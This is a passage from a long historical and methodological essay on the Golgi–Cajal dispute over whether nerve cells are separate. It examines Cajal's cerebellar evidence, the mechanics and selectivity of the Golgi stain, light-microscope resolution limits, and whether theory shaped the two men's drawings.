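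A mossy fiber, by contrast, branches in the granular layer and ends in thick rosettes. These fit against the finger-like dendrite tips of granule cells, so one fiber reaches many granule cells. Each granule cell sends a very thin axon up into the molecular layer, where it splits into a T. The two arms run the length of a fold of the cerebellum and touch the dendrites of many Purkinje cells.

In his Nobel lecture, Ramón y Cajal reasoned that these complicated endings exist "to assure and amplify the contacts" between cells, and that they would be incomprehensible if the cells were continuous. A larger area of contact plausibly makes a signal more certain to cross a boundary between cells. If the cells were fused, a single junction would let the signal through, and it is hard to see why a fiber would coil around most of a dendritic tree.

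An opponent could have answered this argument from purpose by saying that many fusions might carry more current than one, just as a thick cable carries more than a thin one. The endings were stronger evidence against Golgi's version of the network, in which axon branches joined one another and dendrites only fed the cell. Cajal found axon branches ending against cell bodies and dendrites in many places. It would be strange for a climbing fiber to follow one cell's dendrites so closely if those dendrites only took in nourishment.

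Cajal published on the bird retina in the same year and found free endings there too, on the rods and cones that respond to light. De Carlos and Borrell quote the laws he later drew from this early work. He held that axon branches end freely in the gray matter, in close contact with the bodies and dendrites of other cells. From this he inferred that cell bodies and dendrites must conduct, and that the impulse crosses either by contact, as between electrical conductors, or by induction, as between coils of wire. The wording comes from his 1917 autobiography, so it is probably tidier than his thinking in 1888.

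### Berlin, Kölliker and Waldeyer

Few people outside Spain had noticed Cajal's work. Forel, His and Nansen had already suggested that nerve cells were separate, but Cajal had images to show. In October 1889 he took his own Zeiss microscope and his best slides of the cerebellum, retina and spinal cord to the congress of the German Anatomical Society in Berlin. His university refused to fund the trip, so he paid for it himself.

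The Belgian anatomist Arthur van Gehuchten, who was there, remembered Cajal standing alone while others smiled in disbelief, then leading Kölliker into a corner of the demonstration room to look through the microscope. DeFelipe quotes this account and Cajal's own, in which Kölliker promised to repeat the work and told Cajal, "I have discovered you". Van Gehuchten says Kölliker confirmed all the facts within a few months.

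Kölliker's support mattered beyond his reputation because he had earlier failed with Golgi's stain and, according to De Carlos and Borrell, had accepted the reticular theory. By getting the same results with Cajal's procedure, he showed that the free endings did not appear only in Cajal's slides. But he used the same stain, so he would have reproduced any error it caused.

Kölliker opened the 1891 anatomists' congress in Munich with an address titled *Nervenzellen und Nervenfasern* ("Nerve cells and nerve fibers"). He reported that he and Cajal agreed that nerve fibers and cell branches in the brain and spinal cord end in fine twigs that never fuse. If others confirmed this, he said, it would lead to a new view of how the elements of the nervous system relate to one another.

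Kölliker also had an argument that did not depend on free endings. Everyone accepted that motor fibers begin at cells, but Golgi held that sensory fibers begin in the network. His view was understandable as long as nobody had traced a sensory fiber in the spinal cord or brain back to a cell. Kölliker listed sensory fibers that anatomists had traced. Optic nerve fibers start from cells in the retina, hearing nerve fibers connect to cells in the inner ear, and sensory root fibers come from cells in the ganglia beside the spinal cord. Golgi had seen sensory fibers divide in the gray matter and had taken the branches for the fibers' origin, but Kölliker replied that the branches were where the fibers ended.

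Some of these observations were made decades before the black reaction, so doubts about silver staining did not apply to them. They made it unnecessary to assume that fibers arise from a network, but they did not show that the far ends of the fibers stay separate. Kölliker still needed the stain to show that.

Wilhelm Waldeyer, who had looked at Cajal's slides in Berlin, summarized the new research in 1891 and named the unit the "neuron." According to a translation in Today in Science History's *Wilhelm von Waldeyer Quotes*, he used the word for a nerve cell together with its axon and the axon's collaterals and end branches. He stated that axons neither arise from a fiber network nor connect with one. Waldeyer presented the matter as proved, whereas Kölliker had waited for confirmation before announcing a new view.

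### The claims inside the doctrine

Waldeyer's summary covered the anatomy and origin of the neuron. Golgi noted in his Nobel lecture that the neuron's independence in function was clearer at the end of Waldeyer's work and in what others added. By 1906 the doctrine contained at least four claims, each of which could be wrong for its own reasons.

| Subject | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
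| Development | Each neuron grows from one embryonic cell. | Several cells join to build one nerve fiber. |
| Structure | In the adult, the body, dendrites and axon are still one cell, which touches others without fusing. | Branches of two mature cells run into each other. |
| Function | Each neuron acts as a unit in signaling. | Only a whole group of cells, or only part of one, acts as a unit. |
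| Nourishment | The cell body keeps its own branches alive. | A branch cut off from its cell lives on through a neighbor. |

Each claim can be true when another is false, though people on both sides often argued as if they had to be accepted or rejected together. Held described cells that were separate when young and fused in adulthood, which would make the claim about development true and the one about structure false. Two cells could also be anatomically separate yet always act together. Cajal's evidence from the cerebellum bears mainly on structure.

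### Which way the signal runs

A person could accept everything in the table and still reject dynamic polarization, the rule that impulses run from dendrites to axon. Waldeyer's summary, as Golgi quoted it, allowed conduction in either direction, except for motor impulses, which could travel only outward from the cell body. Golgi did not regard polarization as essential to the doctrine either.

Cajal could not watch an impulse move, so he started from places where its direction was obvious. In the eye, a signal must begin in the rods and cones, because they respond to light, and it must leave by the optic nerve. Bipolar cells carry it from the rods and cones to the ganglion cells, whose axons form the nerve. At each step the dendrites face the incoming signal and the axon carries it onward. The same holds for the path from the lining of the nose into the brain. Cajal extended the rule by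 analogy to the rest of the nervous system, and in 1891 he presented it as a law at a medical congress in Valencia. Van Gehuchten had also developed the idea.

The law let anatomists draw arrows showing which way impulses travel. DeFelipe quotes Rafael Lorente de Nó, who used it in 1934 to mark the direction of impulses in the hippocampus and warned that his diagram would mean something quite different if the law did not hold.

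Cajal's law of dynamic polarization was hard to apply to the cells of the spinal ganglia, which send out a single process that splits in two. One branch goes to the spinal cord. The other carries impulses from the skin toward the cell, so the law makes it a dendrite, although it is long and myelinated like an axon. Golgi did not accept that the myelin was just a by-product of length. Cajal also revised his scheme so that the impulse passed directly from one branch to the other without entering the cell body. Golgi answered that both fibers visibly bend toward the body and that no direct path between them exists.

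The lower tips of Cajal's own baskets surround the first stretch of the Purkinje cell's axon, so there an axon acts on another axon instead of on a dendrite or cell body. Sotelo says Cajal accepted this as one of the first exceptions to his law. The law was also wrong about the fibers themselves, because axons and dendrites can carry impulses either way. The law still holds in most cases because the synapse lets signals pass in only one direction. All of these corrections are consistent with the cells being separate.

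### Cajal's Nobel lecture

By 1906 Cajal no longer had to rely on the black reaction. He told his audience in Stockholm that several methods showed the same free endings. The most important was methylene blue, a dye the German scientist Paul Ehrlich had introduced for staining nerves. The Russian histologist Dogiel and Cajal had both used it to confirm the contact between basket cells and Purkinje cells. Cajal, Bielschowsky and Wolff had since seen the same baskets with newer silver methods that color the neurofibrils.

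These stains work differently. Silver chromate fills a cell with an opaque deposit, methylene blue dyes it, and the newer silver methods pick out threads inside it. If the black reaction had failed partway along the basket fibers, there is no obvious reason why the other stains should have stopped in the same place. Their agreement is therefore better evidence than any number of additional Golgi slides. But all the methods depended on the light microscope, so none could reveal a bridge too thin for light to resolve.

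Cajal had also used his opponents' methods, including Bethe's and Donaggio's, to look for fusions. He reported that he had never found a definite one, meaning one that appeared "as clearly and sharply as the free endings". He found none in the nests of fibers around cells, in the terminal boutons, or between the neurofibrils of different neurons. He dismissed the fusions that Held, Holmgren and Wolff had described in the boutons as hypotheses built on "accidental images". If fusions were not an illusion, he thought, they were chance arrangements or deformities, and were negligible compared with the nearly infinite number of free endings.

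This part of Cajal's case is weaker than the agreement of the stains. A fusion between two extremely fine threads would be harder to see than the end of a thick one, so a test that requires equal sharpness favors free endings. A thousand free endings show that they are common but don't rule out a genuine fusion, and calling one a deformity assumes that nerve cells are always separate. Cajal had a stronger argument when he said that nobody had shown him a clear case of fusion.

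Cajal spent much of the lecture answering the claim that chains of cells build nerve fibers, which he had just spent two years studying. The best evidence for this claim was that the far part of a cut nerve could regrow fibers even when the experimenter had put an obstacle between the two ends. Cajal cut the sciatic nerves of young rabbits, dogs and cats, and stained them a few days later with his reduced silver method, a newer silver stain. Thin new fibers had sprouted from the old ones, each continuous with its parent and many ending in a swollen tip. When he and the Romanian neurologist Marinesco examined the scar between separated ends, they found many fine fibers crossing it, often by long detours. The rival experimenters had missed these fibers because their stains did not color fibers without myelin.

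That result traced an apparent success of the chain theory to a failure of its stains. Cajal's own stains might also have been missing something. He admitted that his conclusions could go no further than what the methods of the day revealed, and that a future stain might show closer connections between neurons that seemed only to touch. He could not rule out "some enigmatic system of filaments binding the neuronal whole", like the creepers that link trees in a tropical forest. He found the idea attractive because a continuous network would be simple and convenient, but he thought nature was often more complicated.

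Cajal's concession was real but limited. In the same lecture he called his account of the neuron's form "definitive", and he expected later science to add to the present facts, not overturn them. Hidden filaments would add to the free endings he had already seen, and he did not offer to retract those observations.

Golgi had disputed those endings the day before, claiming that the basket fibers only run past the Purkinje cells into his network. Both men saw fibers come down from the molecular layer, lie against the Purkinje cell bodies and continue a little way below them. In Cajal's account the fibers then gather to a point and stop, while in Golgi's they keep dividing. The brush-like tip of a basket points at the granular layer, where Golgi's network was supposed to be, so either man could easily have mistaken one arrangement for the other on a slide crowded with black fibers.

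The other stains offered a way to check. Golgi knew Cajal's reduced silver method and praised its results as the finest and most important on the fibrils inside nerve cells. But when he discussed the method, he covered only those fibrils and not the baskets.

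## What the black reaction could and could not show

Golgi and Cajal disagreed about where the basket fibers go, and neither knew how the black reaction worked. They knew which chemicals to use and for how long, but not why the silver blackened one cell and left the next clear, or why it sometimes stopped partway along a branch. Both questions affect how reliable the black lines on a slide are as evidence.

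### How silver chromate fills a cell

In *Dynamics of the Golgi method*, Špaček (1989) observed the staining reaction as it happened, more than a century after Golgi published the method. He mounted sections of cerebral cortex, each about 2 by 2 millimeters and 100 micrometers thick, on glass slides. He had already fixed them with aldehydes and soaked them in potassium dichromate. He started the reaction by replacing the dichromate with silver nitrate, and recorded it through the microscope on video and in time-lapse photographs. He then stopped it by replacing the silver nitrate with glycerol and prepared the sections for electron microscopy.

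In the first few minutes, a fine dark precipitate formed at the edges of a section, and a brownish color spread about 0.3 millimeters inward. After about 7 minutes, shrub-like clumps of precipitate appeared. These were nucleation centers, where silver chromate begins to crystallize. Black threads grew out from them and in from the edges, along dendrites and into cell bodies. Sometimes the cell body blackened first, and the deposit then spread into the dendrites.

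The deposit usually advanced along a dendrite at 1 to 7 micrometers a minute. Early on it could move much faster, up to 3 micrometers a second, but after 30 minutes it was very slow. By then many neurons were more or less full.

Under the electron microscope, the earliest deposits inside a cell were tiny tubes and sheets containing scattered grains about 10 nanometers across. The grains grew and merged until they filled the whole width of the branch. They did not cross the cell's outer membrane or those of the compartments inside it. In a second study, *Dynamics of Golgi impregnation in neurons* (1992), Špaček compared the inside of the cell to a ready-made channel along which the precipitate grows.

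Špaček found that only cells with some part inside a nucleation center turned black, which explains why a black cell can sit among clear ones soaked in the same chemicals. The deposit could spread from there to the rest of the cell, but it could not pass through the membrane into the next one. According to the 1992 study, crystals can also grow directly into a cell that the knife has cut open at the surface of the tissue.

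Spacek and Fiala, in an online guide to methods for observing dendritic spines, attribute the stain's selectivity to the frequency of nucleation centers: few cells turn black because few centers form. People still often describe the selectivity as a mystery. Mariotto, Bentivoglio and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical Neuropathology image 1-2018*, write that the stain marks a limited number of cells "serendipitously". Bentivoglio and colleagues call the selectivity "still unexplained" thirty years after Špaček's recordings, which is too strong given the nucleation account.

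It is harder to say why a center forms at one spot and not another, or why the deposit fills nerve cells so readily. *The acidophilic nature of neuronal Golgi impregnation* (1998) reports an experiment on the second question. The experimenters soaked slices of rat brain in different potassium salts, at pH 6 (slightly acid) or pH 7 (neutral), before adding silver nitrate. Dichromate at pH 6 gave the usual dense, even filling. Chromate at pH 7 filled only part of the cell, with a heavy deposit around the nucleus. Phosphate, which contains no chromium, gave the same results at each pH, while chloride and nitrate stained nothing. The experimenters concluded that negative ions with a hydrogen atom and a single charge cause the staining.

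A small change in acidity can determine whether the stain fills a cell completely or only partly. *Studies of the Impregnation of Nervous Tissue* similarly warns that metal stains in general are "most capricious". A slight change in technique can go unnoticed and stain structures other than the intended ones.

The way the deposit spreads is also evidence about nerve cells, although neither Golgi nor Cajal could have used it. If wide openings joined the cells, as in Gerlach's theory, silver chromate that started in one cell should have run on into its neighbors, and slides would normally show groups of joined black cells. Instead, slides are full of single black cells, as they would be if the cells were separate. The argument is weaker against very narrow bridges, because a deposit of 10-nanometer grains might not get through a bridge only slightly wider than that, and might slow almost to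 a stop before reaching it.

### How many cells stain, and whether they are typical

Estimates of the share of neurons that stain depend partly on the recipe. Spacek and Fiala give 1 to 10 percent for the silver stain. *Neuronal Cell Types in the Spinal Trigeminal Nucleus of the Camel Brain* gives 1 to 5 percent for the Golgi–Kopsch variant, and *Golgi-Cox Staining Step by Step* (Zaqout and Kaindl, 2016) gives 1 to 3 percent for Golgi stains in general.

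These rules of thumb can fail depending on how the tissue is prepared. Zaqout and Kaindl warn against fixing adult mouse brains in paraformaldehyde before staining, because the neurons then stain too heavily to study their branches. But in newborn and very young mice, an hour in the same fixative improves the result.

A sample of a few percent is fine for describing nerve cells if it is a fair sample. Pasternak and Woolsey (1975) tested this in *On the "selectivity" of the Golgi-Cox method*, using a variant of the Golgi method with mercuric chloride instead of silver nitrate. They studied a single "barrel" in the mouse cortex, a cluster of cells that handles signals from one whisker. In ten hemispheres, they counted and measured all the neurons in the barrel, both the black ones and the rest, which they made visible with a Nissl stain, a dye that colors every cell body. Between 0.73 and 2.26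 percent of the neurons had turned black, and the average was 1.29 percent.

The black cells measured slightly but significantly larger on average than the rest, so the stain might have been more likely to blacken larger cells. But when Pasternak and Woolsey removed the black deposit and measured the same cells again under the Nissl stain, they were smaller by an amount consistent with the difference, because the deposit had made them look bigger. The black cells were also distributed between the sides and the hollow of the barrel in much the same proportions as the others. Pasternak and Woolsey concluded that the method stains barrel neurons at random.

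Smit and Colon (1969), in *Quantitative analysis of the cerebral cortex*, called the Golgi-Cox stain "aselective" in rabbits. *Modernization of Golgi staining techniques for high-resolution, 3-dimensional imaging of individual neurons* reports that the stain labeled randomly distributed neurons in mouse brains.

All of these results come from the mercury variant, so they apply only indirectly to the stain that Golgi and Cajal used. The barrel study also covered just one small cluster in one layer of the cortex. If a cell has to touch a nucleation center to turn black, neurons with long, spreading branches may be more likely to stain than compact ones. The stained cells can also be typical in size and position without each one staining independently of its neighbors, and that independence matters a great deal for seeing how two cells connect.

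### The chance of staining both cells of a pair

If 3 percent of cells stain, each independently of the rest, the chance that two particular connected cells both stain is 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100. At Pasternak and Woolsey's average of 1.29 percent, the chance is about 1 in 6,000. Even at 10 percent, the top of the published range, it is only 1 in 100.

An anatomist who has already found one black cell has better odds of finding a connected pair, because each of that cell's partners has a 3 percent chance of being black. If 23 different cells send axons to it, the chance that at least one of them is black is 1 − 0.97²³, or about one half. Anatomists can therefore find stained pairs if they look through enough slides, but nearly all of the connections in any one slide are invisible at one end or both.

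The independence assumption is probably wrong for close neighbors, because a single nucleation center can touch several cells. If centers affected only a tenth of the tissue, and 30 percent of the cells in those patches stained and none elsewhere, the overall share would still be 3 percent. But the chance that two connected cells in the same patch-sized neighborhood both stain would be 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.009, or about 1 in 111, ten times the earlier figure. For two cells far apart, in independent patches, it would stay at about 1 in 1,100. These numbers are invented, but clustering undoubtedly makes short connections easier to find than long ones.

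When the black reaction stains several neighboring cells, their branches crowd into the same small space, which makes the area harder to read. The best places to look for contacts between cells are therefore also where branches are most likely to overlap by accident.

Cajal could sometimes work out which cell an axon contacted when only the axon was stained. An axon that branches around an unstained cell body can outline it, which shows the anatomist roughly where the fiber goes. He then has to infer which cell it is from the shape of the empty space and from what he knows of that layer. This works much better for a basket of axon branches around a large Purkinje cell than for a thin fiber that ends on one twig of an unstained dendrite.

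### What a light microscope can separate

Finding both cells of a pair does not settle whether they touch or fuse. The smallest distance at which a light microscope can separate two points is approximately

distance = wavelength / (2 × numerical aperture)

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. Green light has a wavelength of about 550 nanometers, and a very good oil-immersion lens has an aperture of about 1.4, which gives a resolution limit of 550 / (2 × 1.4), or about 200 nanometers. The gap at a synapse, which electron microscopists later measured at 10 to 20 nanometers, is ten to twenty times too small for such a lens to resolve.

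Weaker lenses resolve less detail. Bentivoglio and colleagues viewed Golgi's own slides through a lens with an aperture of 0.65, because they feared that a stronger one would damage the slides. For that lens, the same formula gives a resolution limit of about 420 nanometers.

The resolution limit is the smallest distance at which two objects can be told apart. A single black thread thinner than 200 nanometers can still show up against a pale background, as a blurred line that looks wider than the thread is, but two black surfaces 20 nanometers apart look like one. The stain was therefore very good at revealing thin fibers but could not reveal such narrow gaps between them.

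Anatomists could not see the boundary between connected cells directly. If only one of two connected cells turned black, they could see where its fiber ended but not what it ended against. If both turned black, they could not see the gap between them. No improvement to the stain could have changed this, because the gap was too narrow for a light microscope to resolve.

Ramón y Cajal observed the ends of fibers and inferred the contact from them. He never claimed to have seen a gap. In his Nobel lecture, he suggested that a granular cement, or a special conducting substance, holds the two touching surfaces together.

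The light microscope's limited resolution was just as serious a problem for Golgi, because any fusions in his network would have to be among its thinnest filaments, where a fusion is hardest to tell from a crossing.

A light microscope can still show where a fiber goes, because the fiber's path spans many micrometers. It can show whether an axon's branches gather around a cell body or run past it to mix with other axons. Golgi's and Cajal's theories made different predictions about this, which a good slide stained with the black reaction could test. But no such slide could show whether the cells were separate or joined in a continuous network.

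### Branches that stop and branches that join

On a slide, the apparent end of a nerve fibre, or an apparent join between two fibres, can be real or an artifact. This gives four possible readings, and Golgi and Cajal relied on different ones.

| On the slide | Reading | Who relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| A branch stops. | The branch ends there. | Golgi, for dendrites; Cajal, for dendrites and axons |
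| A branch stops. | The branch goes on, but the stain or the lens no longer shows it. | Golgi, for axons |
| Two branches join. | They have fused. | Golgi, for some fibers in the spinal cord |
| Two branches join. | They only touch, or cross at different depths. | Golgi, for dendrites; Cajal, for dendrites and axons |

The way the stain works easily explains false endings. At 7 micrometers a minute, the deposit covers 210 micrometers in half an hour, and at 1 micrometer a minute it covers only 30. Many axons are far longer than that. Golgi and Cajal left their blocks in silver nitrate for much longer, which gave the deposit more time to reach the tips. But Špaček found that the size of the section, the width of the agar frame around it and how often he renewed the silver nitrate also affected how far the staining went. If the silver runs low in the middle of a thick block, branches there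 could easily be left half full. The razor also cuts branches off, and myelin keeps the silver out, which is one reason Cajal preferred young tissue.

When Bentivoglio and colleagues examined Golgi's surviving slides, they could follow an axon for only a short distance from its cell. Golgi himself wrote, in the caption to a plate of cells from the human cortex, that he could not follow an axon further because it became too thin, yet he described it as "destined to get lost in the diffuse net".

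False junctions appear mostly because the sections are thick. A lens with a numerical aperture of 0.65 keeps a layer only 1 or 2 micrometers deep in sharp focus, so a section 150 micrometers thick contains about a hundred layers. An anatomist can often tell that two crossing fibers are separate by changing the focus and seeing which one blurs first, but this fails when the fibers cross within about a micrometer of each other.

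Bentivoglio and colleagues photographed a section of rabbit cortex at 250 depths, 0.3 micrometers apart, then had a computer keep the darkest point at each position to make a single flat image. This compresses about 75 micrometers of tissue into one plane, so any two black fibers that cross within it will appear to meet. The image shows the whole shape of a cell very well, but it is no evidence that two fibers join, and neither is any drawing that leaves out depth.

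False junctions increase faster than section thickness. If fibers run in random directions, doubling the thickness of a section doubles the length of fiber over each spot and roughly quadruples the number of crossings. Bentivoglio and colleagues estimate that Golgi's sections were about twice as thick as Cajal's, so with equal staining Golgi would have seen about four times as many crossings in the same area. But thinner sections cut off more branches and so produce more false endings. Anatomists still have to compromise, and Zaqout and Kaindl recommend sections of 200 micrometers for studying how dendrites branch and 100 micrometers for studying their spines.

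Silver outside the cells can also mislead. In *Dynamics of Golgi impregnation in neurons*, Špaček reports that when a nucleation center forms outside a cell, the precipitate spreads into the narrow gaps between cells. A thin black line may therefore be a filled gap rather than a fiber. If it ran between two black cells, it would look very much like a connection between them.

Golgi judged dendrites and axons by different rules, and he had some excuse. Some dendrites appear to end in a swelling or a plate against a blood vessel, whereas a fiber that thins until it vanishes looks unfinished. But that fiber may end a little further on without joining anything.

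Cajal was more consistent, since he took stops as real and joins as accidental wherever he found them. That was also a bias, and it happened to suit his theory, but he did more than Golgi to justify it. A stop that still appears after his repeated impregnation is more believable. Silver that fails at random should also leave stumps at varying distances from the cell body, not endings of a regular shape in a regular place. This is not proof, because a feature of the fiber there, such as a sudden narrowing, could halt the deposit every time.

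The baskets around the Purkinje cells are a good test of the two men's readings, because Golgi could have misread them much more easily than Cajal. Golgi would be wrong if the tips of the baskets merely lay over or under other black fibers in a thick section, at the edge of a layer full of them. Cajal would be wrong only if the silver had failed to stain the fibers beyond a point just below the cell body, in basket after basket.

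## Why Golgi and Cajal drew different pictures

Overlapping fibers in a thick section could have led Golgi to mistake crossings for junctions, but they don't explain why his drawings of the cerebellum changed. Historians and philosophers often attribute the disagreement between his pictures and Cajal's to theory-ladenness, which means that what an observer sees or records depends on what the observer already believes.

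### What theory-ladenness means

The American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson gave the idea its name. *Patterns of Discovery* (Hanson 1965, first published in 1958) opens with two microbiologists looking at the same slide. One sees a clot left in the cell by poor staining, while the other sees a cell organ, a "Golgi body", and points out that fixing and staining is the standard way to find one. The example resembles the long real-life dispute over the Golgi apparatus.

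In Hanson's best-known example, the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watch the dawn together. Tycho thinks the sun moves around the earth, and Kepler thinks the earth turns. Hanson argues that in an important sense they don't see the same thing, because what people already know about a thing shapes how they observe it.

Thomas Kuhn took up the idea a few years later in *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962). He describes an experiment in which people briefly saw playing cards, some of them in the wrong color, such as a red six of spades. At first people saw only ordinary cards. Once they had learned that odd ones existed, they recognized them as soon as they had time to identify any card at all. Kuhn suspected from such experiments that "something like a paradigm is prerequisite to perception itself". A paradigm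 is the set of shared examples and assumptions that a science works from.

The blog post *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (2011) points out that Hanson's claim was vague and stayed vague when Kuhn defended it. Part of the problem is that "see" can refer to what reaches the eye or to what the viewer takes it to be. Tycho and Kepler could have sketched the same sunrise and still disagreed about what was moving, whereas Golgi and Cajal's sketches themselves differed.

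The claim that Golgi's belief in a network shaped his drawings has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the belief changed what he saw, so that separate fibers looked joined to him. In the weak version, he saw much the same tangle as anyone else, but the belief affected which fibers he picked out, which ones he joined up and how he drew them. If the belief changed what he saw, he should have drawn a network for as long as he believed in one. If it only affected his choices, he could have still believed in a network but drawn separate axons when a drawing had some other purpose.

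Kuhn's card experiment supports the strong version less than it seems to. People misread the cards at a glance and got them right with practice, whereas Golgi could look at a slide for as long as he liked, over many years.

### How Golgi's drawings changed

Raviola and Mazzarello (2011), in *The diffuse nervous network of Camillo Golgi*, compared the drawings in Golgi's papers from 1873 to 1885 with those in his 1906 Nobel lecture. In the early drawings of the cerebellum and the olfactory bulb, the branches of different axons are independent of one another. In the lecture's drawing of the cerebellum, a network of branching and fusing axons fills the whole granular layer. Raviola and Mazzarello conclude that Golgi at first drew nerve cells as discrete units and merged their axons only later in life, when he had the reticular theory to defend.

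So Golgi can't have seen a network from the start and simply drawn it, but he did believe in one long before 1906. In his 1885 monograph he argued for the diffuse nerve network, and in one caption he described an axon disappearing into it. For a time, then, he wrote about a network that his drawings of these two regions did not show. This is hard to reconcile with the strong version. A defender could say that the belief took hold slowly and changed his perception only after decades, but then its effect would be much weaker than the one Kuhn described.

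Golgi's early drawings also conflict with his later views on the direction of nerve signals. Bentivoglio and colleagues found that in an untranslated 1883 treatise, he drew an arrow on every nerve cell, pointing from the dendrites to the axon. They think the arrows show that he understood which way the signal travels. If so, he drew something close to Cajal's law of dynamic polarization eight years before Cajal announced it, though he later argued against that law in Stockholm.

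Golgi's drawings may have changed partly because their purpose did. He drew one of his 1885 plates, of cells from the human cortex, to show where the axon begins and how it branches, and he colored the axons red. Such a plate shows cells one at a time, so they look separate whatever the artist believes about their far ends. In 1906 he wanted to show the network itself.

Golgi may also have had new slides. He returned to nerve tissue in the 1890s, after years of studying malaria, and changed his staining recipe, probably to get a lighter deposit. If the later slides showed more of the fine fibers in the granular layer, they would also have shown more crossings. Nobody can check this properly because most of his slides have disappeared.

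### From the slide to the page

An anatomist who distrusted his own judgment could have photographed the slide instead of drawing it. De Rijcke (2008), in *Light Tries the Expert Eye*, found that neuroanatomists of the period longed for a mechanical way to make pictures, but few would give up drawing. They complained that photographs contained too much detail or too little, and that the important features did not stand out.

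Cajal made his own photographic plates, and the Spanish photographic society named him its honorary president in 1900, yet only three of his scientific articles on nerve tissue contain photographs. He explained in 1907 that a photograph could match a good drawing only if the section was between 1 and 10 micrometers thick. In a thicker section, the camera records one plane sharply and blurs the rest.

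He tried several ways around this. He combined photographs from three depths on one plate, but thought the result was too poor to justify the work. He also made stereoscopic pairs, with one photograph for each eye. These could need exposures of half an hour to an hour. By 1918 he was experimenting with film, so that a viewer could watch the focus move down through the section.

To make a drawing, Cajal focused the microscope on one plane and drew whatever was sharp, then refocused and added the next plane to the same sheet. The finished picture therefore combines details that nobody saw through the microscope at the same time. In his figure of the cortex of an eight-day-old rabbit, published in 1891, every line is equally sharp and only the thickness of the lines suggests depth. The wood engravers who reproduced his drawings needed clear outlines, which encouraged this style, but De Rijcke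 adds that Cajal also played down details he thought superfluous.

Both men used the camera lucida, a mirror or prism fitted to the microscope that makes the specimen appear to lie on the drawing paper for tracing. Cajal used one for most of the figures in his 1891 paper, but he found it troublesome and kept it mainly for large cells and wide areas. Golgi's laboratory bought three between 1877 and 1880.

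A camera lucida helps an anatomist draw a fiber's course and proportions accurately, but it cannot show whether two fibers join. Where their tracings meet on the paper, the anatomist has to decide whether to draw a crossing or a junction. In 1893 the Russian histologist Dogiel, who also did work that supported Cajal, used a camera lucida to draw two cells from the human retina sharing one thick dendrite, which he regarded as a bridge between them. DeFelipe cites this drawing as an example of a mistaken observation that the device did not prevent.

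In a passage quoted in *Unraveling Cajal's view of the olfactory system*, Cajal warned that the stain sometimes runs from one fiber to another where they cross, imitating a branch or an anastomosis. He advised using high-power lenses and accepting a branch only if it lay in the same focal plane as the fiber and had the small triangular thickening that he said was never missing from a real fork. The rule is sensible but not neutral, because if two axons really did fuse without a thickening, Cajal would have rejected the junction and drawn them apart.

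Alexander Hill of Cambridge thought no rule could work. In an 1896 address to the Neurological Society, he said that a microscopist looking at a black-stained preparation cannot distinguish "between contact and continuity of substance". He was right about the finest contacts, which a light microscope cannot resolve. The weak version of theory-ladenness is most plausible for these contacts, because the anatomist has to draw something but cannot tell from the slide what to draw.

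### Two ideals of a faithful picture

In *Objectivity* (2007), the historians Daston and Galison distinguish three ideals behind scientific pictures. Illustrators who follow truth-to-nature correct a specimen's flaws to show the perfect form behind it. Under mechanical objectivity, which spread in the mid-nineteenth century, scientists must record what appears, flaws included, without imposing their own interpretation. Under trained judgment, which became common in the twentieth century, experts may emphasize what they judge important.

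In a shorter account, *Scientific Forms of Sight*, Galison (2014) uses Golgi and Cajal to show the first two ideals in conflict. Golgi told his Stockholm audience that his figures followed nature but were simplified and "semi-schematic". Galison reads this as an example of the older ideal, with Golgi correcting his pictures to fit what he thought he knew, that the brain is one connected net. Cajal was so angry that he could hardly stay in his seat, and he later called Golgi's images "artificially distorted and falsified". In *The Drive for Objectivity*, Strevens argues that the insult could hurt only because Golgi also cared about objectivity, and quotes Golgi's claim that his figures were "exactly prepared according to nature".

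This contrast fits how the two men defended their pictures better than how they made them. Galison's example of mechanical objectivity is the physiologist Otto Funke, who drew the yellow fringe at the edge of his microscope's field even though he knew the lens caused it. Cajal instead merged many planes into one, left out what he considered unimportant, and drew schematic cells with arrows to explain his law of dynamic polarization. By these definitions, he was exercising trained judgment some years early.

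The word "semi-schematic" does not explain Golgi's net either. According to DeFelipe, Golgi used the same word in the caption to his first published drawing from the black reaction. It showed a dog's olfactory bulb, one of the two regions in which Raviola and Mazzarello found separate axons in his early work. Simplifying a picture left him free to add a net, but he already had that freedom when he published the olfactory bulb drawing in 1875.

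### Did they have the same evidence?

In *From images to physiology*, Mazzarello (2018) calls the dispute a case of "theory-driven perception of the same morphological evidence". In his account, Golgi had a holistic idea of the brain, while Cajal came to the microscope thinking of nerve cells as independent units. Strevens makes the stronger claim that each man, looking at the same nerve tissue, observed just what his theory predicted.

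Golgi and Cajal used the same stain, but their slides differed. Cajal relied heavily on birds and very young mammals, and stained his blocks repeatedly. Golgi's monograph includes adult tissue and often doesn't give the animal's age, though he used newborn animals and even fetuses for the spinal cord. Golgi's sections were probably thicker, although the Public Domain Review's *Early Illustrations of the Nervous System* says Cajal's were. Golgi therefore had more crossing fibers to sort out and probably more axons that faded early, so each man's slides made his conclusion easier to reach.

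The surviving slides give some idea of how hard it was for Golgi to trace axons. Thirteen of the 38 contain cerebellum, the region where his drawings changed most, but few of these are clear. In some, the axons in the white matter run side by side in bundles and then meet in a mesh of beaded fibers going in different directions. Bentivoglio and colleagues think that Golgi could follow single axons within a bundle but probably lost them where the bundles met. Someone with no theory could have lost them there too. Golgi's belief in a network would have mattered only afterward, when he had to say where the fibers went.

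Bentivoglio and colleagues admit that they can't look at the slides as if they knew nothing of the past 150 years. The dates are also a problem, because Golgi signed only six of the slides, and five of those are from 1899, well after the monograph.

With careful focusing, the same slides also show dendritic spines on some of the cells in the cortex, although other cells look smooth. Golgi did not describe spines in his 1885 monograph, and when he drew them on Purkinje cells in 1901, he did not comment on them. He most likely took them for specks of silver. If so, a belief about the stain, rather than about networks, shaped his drawings.

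Cajal wrote in 1888 that he, too, had at first taken the spines for a disorderly precipitate, but changed his mind because they kept appearing, even where the rest of the staining was very delicate. De Rijcke reports that Cajal was just as wary of the free nerve endings, which uneven silver staining could have produced, until he had found them consistently. This caution does not fit well with the idea that he simply saw what he expected.

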